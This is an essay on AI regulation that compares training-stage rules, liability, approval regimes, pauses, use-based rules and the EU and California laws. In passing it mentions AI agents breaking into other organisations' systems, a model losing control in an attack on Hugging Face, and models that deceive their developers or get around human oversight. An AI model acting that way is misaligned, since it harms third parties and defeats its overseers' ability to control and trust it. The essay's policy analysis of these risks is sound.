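
At the start of training, the regulator may not know whether the release will be open or closed. If it thinks a closed release is 80% likely, the average probability of harm is 3.8%. This is below the cut-off, so a regulator that had to decide then would let the developer go ahead with either plan. The public would gain 0.79B on average from a closed release and lose 2.15B from an open one, for an expected gain of about 0.2B. If the regulator waited for the release plan and stopped only open releases, the expected gain would be about 0.63B, three times as much.

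Step 1 is a good reason to delay the final decision and to judge a release plan instead of a model. The regulator can also ask for a different plan, such as one that keeps the weights closed for the first year. But this doesn't justify doing nothing earlier, and waiting is safe only if the developer can prevent harm during training and internal use.

A test's accuracy also depends on how a model is deployed. A test that gives models no tools might catch 80% of those that would do harm as chatbots but only 40% of those that would do harm as agents. For agents, testing the flagged models would then be worthwhile above a ratio of 1.1 instead of 0.57, and banning them would be better above a ratio of 6.8 instead of 20.5. The weaker test is therefore still worth having, but over a narrower range of ratios.

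### Trigger and verdict

The same threshold can trigger scrutiny or determine whether a developer may proceed. A false positive does much less harm when the threshold only triggers scrutiny, because the developer of a harmless model only has to report, secure or test it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI use this distinction to assign different roles to three kinds of threshold.

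They would use compute only as the first filter. Capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, would be the main trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause if necessary. Risk thresholds set the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds ideal in principle because they concern what society cares about, but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide a case.

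Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

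The 4.8% cut-off in the example is also a risk threshold, and a regulator would struggle to use it because nobody can measure *q* that precisely. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out the steps by which a model could cause the harm, and finally ask what ability would push the risk over the limit without safeguards. Testers can look for that ability more reliably than they can estimate the risk.

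This method can produce thresholds that are too strict. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. Disaster may be unlikely because, for example, attackers have no access to the model or defences have improved. But a company whose plans depend on a low risk estimate has an incentive to produce one. Koessler and colleagues therefore want both kinds of estimate to inform decisions without settling them automatically. Exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify the regulator, carry out deeper tests or stop.

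### Early control and late knowledge

The best time to decide also depends on how easily someone can correct a mistake. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and controlling it is expensive and slow. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

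Rules on training face the first half of this dilemma, and rules on use face the second. Collingridge advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. A closed release often meets this standard. OpenAI, for instance, restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day.

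Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of bringing the public a benefit of B a year and a 5% chance of doing 10B of harm a year instead. Suppose also that it takes a year to find out which, either by testing the model or by releasing it and watching what happens.

With closed weights, releasing the model immediately carries an expected harm of 0.5B in the first year, after which the developer can withdraw it if necessary. Waiting for the tests would forgo nearly B of benefit, so it is better to release the model. With open weights, the model and the quality of the evidence are the same, but a harmful model might continue to do damage for ten years. That raises the expected harm to 5B, so it is better to wait for the tests.

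This calculation assumes that a delay prevents the harm. If an equally dangerous model is already available to download, waiting gives up a year of benefit and prevents very little harm. Open release also lets outside researchers find faults that the developer missed, which partly makes up for being unable to recall the model.

### Regulation compared with liability

Someone who wants to wait for better evidence might prefer liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls accidents better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

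One argument for liability is that a developer usually knows more about its model than a government does and can choose the cheapest precaution. But developers' knowledge has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about the security of their own test environments. Liability also costs less to administer when accidents are rare, because courts act only after somebody is harmed, while a regulator has to inspect everyone.

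The other two factors favour regulating the gravest risks. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $20 million a year. If victims have an even chance of tracing the harm to the company and winning in court, this falls to $10 million. A company that thought only about liability would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk.

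Compulsory insurance could make up part of the difference. But Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, points out that someone would have to price risks that are hard to measure and have little history. He also asks how a court would tell a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

Shavell's theory allows regulation and liability to be used together. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that carry serious hazards to health or the environment, and leave typical torts mainly to liability. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about individual risks to set the right level of care, and companies that may escape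 paying in full have too little reason to take care. Applied to AI, this suggests using training-stage rules for harms too large for any developer to pay for, and liability for smaller harms whose causes a court can trace.

### Approval in the manner of medicines

A regulator could also bar developers from releasing a model until they had proved it safe, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use "approval regulation" to mean a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results.

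They think a simple copy of this system would work poorly for advanced AI. The product is harder to define, because a medicine has a fixed chemical composition, while a model may change after its tests when someone fine-tunes it or connects new tools. Some possible harms of AI are also so poorly understood that nobody can put a meaningful probability on them. Risks can spread from one system or group of people to others, and responsibility is divided among the many companies that build, adapt and deploy a system.

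Developers released new models before the biology trial with novices had finished. A licence that depended on such a trial might be granted only after developers had moved on.

Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests and experience with other AI regulation could overcome some of these problems with approval. A government could therefore begin with rules that trigger testing and reporting, then add approval decisions about particular dangers once the tests are good enough.

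Approval agencies also tend to wrongly block products more often than they wrongly approve them, because the public notices when an approved product harms people but rarely notices a useful product that never appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that regulators usually prevent bad things but also prevent good ones. Its nuclear example exaggerates, claiming that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1975 and that regulators prevented any plants from being built until 2023. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and many reactors opened in the 1970s and 1980s. But the general point fits the arithmetic above, since an agency that ignores lost benefits will act as if H/B were higher than it is.

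### Pauses and bans

A pause or a ban stops every model within its scope, without trying to sort beneficial from harmful. It accepts the loss of beneficial models either to avoid missing harmful ones or to gain time. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI companies to pause for at least six months (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Later that year, the organisers of a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause (Astral Codex Ten).

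The participants proposed several alternatives. A "surgical" pause would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most advanced models to study, and would last no longer than the country's lead over its rivals. A "regulatory" pause would last until an agency existed to inspect new models. A total stop would have no planned end. It was for people who thought that even testing a very advanced model might be catastrophic, or that the model would deceive its inspectors.

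Nora Belrose, one of the opponents, argued that pauses block the feedback that makes AI safer. Researchers try a method on a model, see how it fails and improve it, so they need advanced models to work with. She thought that research done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. She also expected some researchers to move to countries without a pause, and illegal laboratories to be less careful than legal ones. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, leaving less time to find and fix problems than gradual progress would.

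Supporters reply that a pause is meant to give researchers time to study how to control the models they already have, and governments time to prepare for more powerful ones. A surgical pause answers part of Belrose's objection, because it would begin only once researchers had advanced models. But someone would have to recognise the right moment to start, and Astral Codex Ten admits that perhaps nobody would know when dangerous AI was close or how large the lead was.

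The screening example illustrates this disagreement. Suppose a year's pause deprives the public of a tenth of the benefit of each of the 990 harmless models, or 99B in total. If researchers use the year to develop safeguards that prevent half the harm, or 5H, the pause is worthwhile when H/B is above 19.8. If the safeguards prevent only a twentieth of the harm, H/B must be above 198. If the pause causes a dangerous leap afterwards, it may not be worthwhile at any ratio. David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause, concluded after the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions of this kind rather than values.

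Events in 2026 provided some evidence for each side. When OpenAI used a model internally on long tasks, it discovered failures that its tests had missed, which supports Belrose's point about feedback. But companies learned about some weaknesses in their controls only after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's training halts suggest that a short pause with a specific security goal is possible, though they provide little evidence about a long pause across a whole industry.

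### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

According to Sanders's Senate office, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei made a similar statement about other countries in February. Their condition reflects the danger that if one developer paused alone, the others would catch up.

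In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban some systems. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also planned a bill to temporarily ban "recursive" AI.

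According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune the covered systems, or deploy any they had not yet released.

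This is a regulatory pause that prohibits training based on the amount of compute used, at least for a time. Belrose's objection is stronger against it than against a pause on larger models alone, because safety researchers often need to fine-tune a model to test it or correct its behaviour. The pause could also last indefinitely if the government never finished staffing the department, whether or not it intended that result. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that temporary bans sometimes become permanent, and gave the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as an example.

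President Trump opposes these measures. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as telling the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The accord that he and the heads of several technology companies signed that month is voluntary. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation would take. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that new limits will get some Republican support but will still be difficult to pass.

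### What a ban on self-improving AI would cover

A ban doesn't have to separate beneficial systems from harmful ones, but it still has to define which systems it covers. This is particularly hard for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Casar said his bill targets this process, which Common Dreams describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Under that definition, a company could escape the ban by having an employee approve each step.

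The bill's wording is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The bill instead bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the article concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

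That conclusion is plausible because AI already contributes substantially to its own development. Reason cites METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mainly because of AI used in the research. A court might debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but automation is a separate ground for the ban.

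The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. As The Standard describes it, the House bill covers systems that surpass human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. A model that performs as well as people on many tasks, but better on only some, could be illegal under the first definition and legal under the second. The difference matters to developers because reckless breaches of certain provisions could lead to up to 20 years in prison.

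Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and what would happen if the agent also ran experiments and selected the best results. He is more sympathetic to a rule requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, although he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Such a rule could define self-improvement broadly enough to include the coding agent, because a false positive would lead to an extra test instead of a ban.

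## What rules on use can and cannot reach

A law against fraud covers a fraudster who uses a language model just as it covers one who uses a telephone, so it doesn't have to mention AI. A ban on self-improving AI, by contrast, has to define what it bans. This difference is a large part of the appeal of step 6, the claim that regulation should apply to use. But rules on use might miss the most serious harms, even if training-stage rules had every fault their critics allege.

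### The case for regulating use

a16z compares AI to a hammer. If someone uses a hammer to hurt another person, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell manufacturers how to make hammers. The firm also points to the early internet, when American law placed no duties on the development of TCP/IP, the protocol that networked computers use to exchange data, but held people responsible for what they did with it. In most cases, it argues, harmful conduct is already illegal whatever tools people use. The government's main task is therefore to enforce existing law, which may mean training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI.

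Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, including AI developers, so it stands to gain from lighter rules on development. But others without its investments reach similar conclusions. IEEE Spectrum published an essay titled *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* in February 2026. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make a more academic case in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Three of the four work at universities and the fourth works at Microsoft Research.

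Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a rule needs a goal. Programs that screen job applicants, borrowers and tenants all help to make decisions about people, so one law can require all of them to be fair and to explain their results. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. Those uses raise concerns about unsuitable content, invented facts and security flaws, which have little in common. A rule for the model as a whole has to ignore the details that make each use risky, and can rely only on technical properties such as compute. Wang and colleagues call such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

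Companies can also get around a technical definition. Wang and colleagues cite European legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. A rule based on a crop's effects would have been harder to avoid.

Laws on use already apply to some AI products. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* cites HIPAA, an American medical privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare but still limits what AI tools can do with patients' data. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* praises the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for acting against fake reviews without pursuing the companies whose models can write them. Neither rule need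 affect people who use the same models for honest work.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. Governments regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, as well as how people use them. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is sympathetic to critics of rules on models, notes that car manufacturers must allow for failures caused by "ordinary abuse", even if a contract forbids it. Fortune suggests treating AI like driving or practising medicine, but drivers and doctors must pass tests before they start.

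Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules on use can be more burdensome than rules on models, because compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI, which also hurts developers. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI development, while far more businesses use AI. Suppose a rule on models costs each of 10 developers $20 million, and a rule on use costs each of 100,000 businesses $10,000. The first costs $200 million in total and the second $1 billion. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* similarly argues that regulating only by use sounds friendlier to markets but often covers far more activity. This objection applies to new paperwork for every business that uses AI, but it has little force against enforcing the fraud laws that honest businesses already obey.

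### A hospital and an anonymous attacker

Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The regulator knows who operates the tool, what it is for and which patients it affects. The regulator can require the hospital to test the tool on its own past records before relying on it.

The developer may have found that the tool ranked 4% of urgent patients too low, while the hospital finds that it does so for 12% of those over 80. Out of 1,000 urgent patients of that age, the tool would rank 120 too low instead of 40. The hospital could have a nurse check every low ranking for a patient over 80 and use the tool normally for everyone else. A regulator looking at the underlying model during training could not have written such a precise rule, because the error rate depends on the hospital's patients and on how its nurses write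 their notes.

This works only if the hospital is able and willing to do the checks. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that a technically sound model can still do harm in an institution with bad incentives or too little oversight. One of his examples is a hiring system that ranked applicants lower if they had attended women's colleges, because it had inherited bias from earlier hiring decisions. A large hospital may have statisticians who would notice a similar problem, but a small clinic may not.

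Suppose someone downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it on a private computer to plan an attack on a water company. The regulator doesn't know this person exists. The attack is already a serious crime, so a further law against using AI for it would add little. Even for ordinary fraud, punishment may deter few people if offenders are hard to catch. If each fraud brings in $10,000 and the police solve one in 500, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million before fraud lost money on average. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about the penalty.

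It can also be hard to identify the users of a closed model. Benjamin Laufer describes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* how the US government required Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Soon afterwards, a Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model and made the weights public, so a rule of this kind could not control who used them.

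Supporters of step 6 can reply that the attacker depends on other people, whom the government can find. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the whole "risk chain" of a harmful use and strengthening the barriers outside the AI system. For example, a water company can secure its network, and a supplier of synthetic DNA can check its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case for defences outside the model. Such measures work whichever model the attacker has, and they may be the best protection once a dangerous model is freely available. But they are rules on water companies and DNA suppliers, so they do not show that rules on the use of AI are enough.

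### What a rule on use needs

The two examples suggest four conditions for a rule that controls use by making people answer for the harm they cause.

1. Somebody can identify the user.
2. Investigators can trace the harm to what the user did.
3. The harm is small enough to put right afterwards.
4. Someone responsible is able to pay.

Without the first condition, the authorities have nobody to give orders to or punish. Without the second, a user can break the rule and blame something else. The third matters because a court can order stolen money returned but cannot bring back people killed in an epidemic. The fourth matters because an order to pay compensation does little for victims if the defendant is bankrupt.

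| Case | Identifiable user? | Traceable harm? | Harm small enough to put right? | Someone able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage tool | Yes | Usually, from patient records | Often, but not after a death | Yes, the hospital or its insurer |
| Biased hiring tool | Yes | Often in the statistics, less often for one applicant | Yes | Usually |
| Phishing by a gang abroad | Seldom | Partly | Usually, for each victim | Seldom |
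| Epidemic started with help from an open model | Perhaps never | Perhaps | No | No |

However, a rule on use can apply before any harm occurs. The hospital in the example had to test its tool before relying on it, so the rule could prevent some deaths, which no court could remedy. The third and fourth conditions matter less for preventive rules like this, but the regulator still has to know who the user is. A nuclear power station that uses AI could cause enormous damage, but it is easier to regulate than an anonymous person with a laptop because it has an address, a licence and inspectors.

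Step 6 is therefore right about much of the everyday use of AI by established organisations, but wrong about users nobody can find in time. Wang and colleagues allow for this by accepting rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort. They set three conditions: rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule does more good than harm. They add that regulating the technology can be appropriate when the aim is to make something impossible, not just illegal.

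An attack with an engineered virus clearly meets the first part of their test if the attacker is anonymous. AI's responsibility for the danger is more debatable, since novices who used mid-2025 models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than those who didn't. A government might still decide that the evidence justifies testing new models but not banning them.

### Building on a model someone else trained

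Even a known and careful user may not have the information it needs. Laufer gives the example of a company that adapts a large developer's general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes for clinics. The company can compare the summaries with the notes, ask doctors to review them and monitor errors, but it cannot easily find weaknesses that came from the original model.

Suppose the model tends to leave out negative findings when a note is very long. The company might notice the missing findings in its tests and, without knowing the cause, adjust its instructions until the problem seemed to go away. If the developer had found the same fault in another product, it could have explained the cause. But the developer may not know how long a doctor's notes usually are or which omissions are dangerous. Neither company alone has enough information to judge the product's safety.

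The software company also cannot rely on the developer's test results, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the company's prompts and fine-tuning may change how the model behaves. It has to test its own version, and test it again if the developer changes the underlying model.

Divided knowledge also makes it hard to decide who should pay. American product liability law can hold every company in the supply chain liable to an injured person and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. But the maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it. This works for a car's brakes, which remain a recognisable part of the car, but a company that fine-tunes a model changes the component itself. Wang and colleagues expect that courts will have to work out who made each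 change and how it contributed to the harm, which would make cases longer and more expensive.

The law could make the company that sells the finished product solely responsible, which would at least give victims someone to sue. That company could demand information and compensation from the developer in its contract. A hospital group might have the bargaining power to get them, but a startup choosing between a few large developers probably wouldn't. So a rule on use would work better alongside a duty on developers to document known weaknesses, which they could fulfil before release. Wang and colleagues doubt rules on models, but they say that developers should not be exempt from responsibility for what happens downstream.

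The Knight essay recommends that companies using AI assess the risks of their own application, not systemic risks. This division is sensible because a company that makes software for clinics cannot judge whether the underlying model could help an attacker design a toxin. But someone else then has to make that judgement, and the essay recommends involving outside experts rather than leaving it to the developer alone.

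### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

A rule on one company can also change what another company does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Laufer says the paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

The game has two players, a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one field. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and either decides how much to add to each or withdraws, in which case neither company earns anything. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance. Each further improvement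 costs more than the last.

An earlier version of the paper also analyses a simpler game in which the companies choose only safety. Let *x* be the safety of the developer's model and *y* the safety of the finished product. If revenue equals *y* and the companies split it equally, the formulas are:

developer's profit = *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist's profit = *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

Without regulation, the specialist always adds 0.25 to the safety of the model, because any further increase would cost more than it earned. The developer adds 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

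Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 itself, and it will, because it still makes a small profit of 0.04. The developer then gets half the revenue, or 0.2, without spending anything, which is slightly more than the 0.19 it made before. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. Without the law, the developer would have earned less by not investing, because the specialist would have raised the safety level only to 0.25.

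The table gives the result of several rules in this example, worked out from the formulas.

| Minimum for the developer's model | Minimum for the finished product | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
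| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist alone lowers safety only if it is weak, between 0.375 and 0.5. A much stricter minimum doubles safety but leaves the specialist with no profit, so any extra cost would drive it out of the market. Regulating both companies gives the best result, making the product twice as safe and leaving both better off than with no rule. Each company would like the other to invest more but cannot rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

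In the simpler game, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, equal or not, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove a similar result for the full game, provided that without regulation both companies would invest in safety as well as performance. They find that a rule on the developer alone never backfires.

How far this applies to real companies depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats safety as a single quantity, so a specialist willing to pay can make up for anything the developer leaves out. A company that summarises doctors' notes may be unable to repair a hidden fault at any price, and then a careless developer would do more damage than the model predicts. The model also has only one developer. If several competed, a specialist with a legal duty might choose the safest AI model on offer, which would give developers a reason to invest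 more. Finally, the model assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly, which no real regulator can.

For a rule to backfire, the market also has to reward safety, because companies that would invest nothing in safety without a rule cannot invest less under one. The market may offer little reward for preventing rare disasters that mostly hurt people who never bought the product. The model identifies a danger for lawmakers to look for, especially if they propose a modest rule for companies that use AI and none for their suppliers, but Laufer says it does not measure the effect of any existing law.

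### Lists and purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

A law can regulate a dangerous thing and its use together. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. It also lists chemicals in three schedules, which governments and inspectors use to decide where to look.

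Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which factories use in large quantities to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare it but may keep making it.

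The purpose test covers chemicals that the lists leave out. Chlorine is on none of them, because water companies and factories use so much of it, but using it as a weapon still breaches the treaty. Investigators concluded that a Syrian military helicopter did so in 2018 by dropping chlorine on the town of Douma. Governments added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only after the 2018 poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, but the purpose test already prohibited them as weapons. The European rules on modified crops had no such test to catch producers who switched techniques.

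A similar law for AI could list abilities or kinds of model that require declaration and inspection, and prohibit any model that someone develops or uses for a forbidden purpose. Developers of ordinary models would have few duties, and no one could escape the law by using a new technique.

The comparison with chemicals fails first on quantity. Ordering ten tonnes of a chemical for an experiment that needs ten grams gives an inspector evidence of the buyer's purpose. A medical researcher and an attacker each need only one copy of a model, and either can make as many more as they like. An inspector can also measure how much of a chemical is missing, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original.

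Chemicals are also easier to list than AI models, because a model can change after someone has classified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's strict limits on sarin, a Schedule 1 chemical, work partly because hardly anyone needs it. Most capable AI models are more like chlorine, which has so many ordinary uses that a strict limit would do a lot of harm. For chlorine, the treaty relies on the purpose test. An attack can be condemned under that test, but the test did not prevent the one on Douma, five years after Syria joined the treaty.

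The comparison works better for the equipment behind a model. Large clusters of AI chips take up space, use a lot of electricity and come from few suppliers, so an inspector can count them. A specialised program for designing toxins is also closer to a Schedule 1 chemical than a chatbot is. Few people need such a program, and a developer that keeps the weights closed can ask each of them why they need it.

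## How current laws divide the work between training and use

Most recent laws and bills on advanced AI combine rules on models with rules on what people do with them, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers both chemicals and purposes. They differ in what brings a company under the law, when its duties begin, and whether anyone outside the company judges the model itself. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had such laws. Congress had several proposals but had passed none.

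### Two tracks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for systems with particular uses.

The EU AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, give information to the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act imposes more duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

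The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. A 90-day training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady speed would pass the threshold on day 25. But the developer would know the total when it reserved the chips, so it may have to notify the Commission before training starts.

The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it. The developer doesn't need a licence to release the model, but the Commission can carry out its own evaluation, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses.

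The Act is less clear about models that never leave the company. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but according to its preamble, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company testing a research model it never meant to release, as OpenAI was in July 2026, could cite the exemption, and the Commission could cite the preamble in response.

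The other set of rules covers high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as certain machines and medical devices. The rest are meant for a listed purpose, such as recruiting staff, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, arrange for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. For most listed purposes, the provider checks its own compliance.

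These duties have not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. So the EU, which many people regard as the leading regulator of AI uses, has put its rules on models into effect first.

### The trouble with "intended purpose"

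The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition works well for a hospital triage tool, because the provider can't sell the tool without describing what it does.

A general-purpose assistant has no such description. Suppose a manager at a small company pastes 200 job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best ten. Selecting job applicants is on the high-risk list, but the company never bought a recruitment system. The chatbot's provider may have described it only as a helpful assistant, and may have told customers not to use it for hiring.

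Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The small company might then have to document training data it has never seen. A court might instead decide that the manager had only used the chatbot, without changing its purpose, in which case nobody would have the provider's duties. The information that developers of general-purpose AI must pass on would help a software company that builds a recruitment product, but it would do little for a manager using a chatbot in a browser.

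The list also mainly covers things that identifiable organisations do openly. No provider would say its system is intended for designing a toxin or breaking into a water company. The EU therefore has to address those dangers through its rules on models, which apply according to a model's capabilities rather than its stated purpose.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic says the threshold is an acceptable starting point but may miss some powerful models. Most of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

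Those large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers must post a report before they make a new model available to third parties. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

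SB 1047 would have forbidden a release that left an unreasonable risk. SB 53 instead requires a company to describe its precautions and then take them, and no official decides whether the model is safe enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose what they know while officials develop the means to check it. The report lists many questions that are still undecided, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

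SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their own models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the required framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. The company must also consider the risk that a model will get around human oversight, and send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

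They also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Under the final law, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might have been reportable only under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is a serious gap because warnings are most useful before anyone is hurt.

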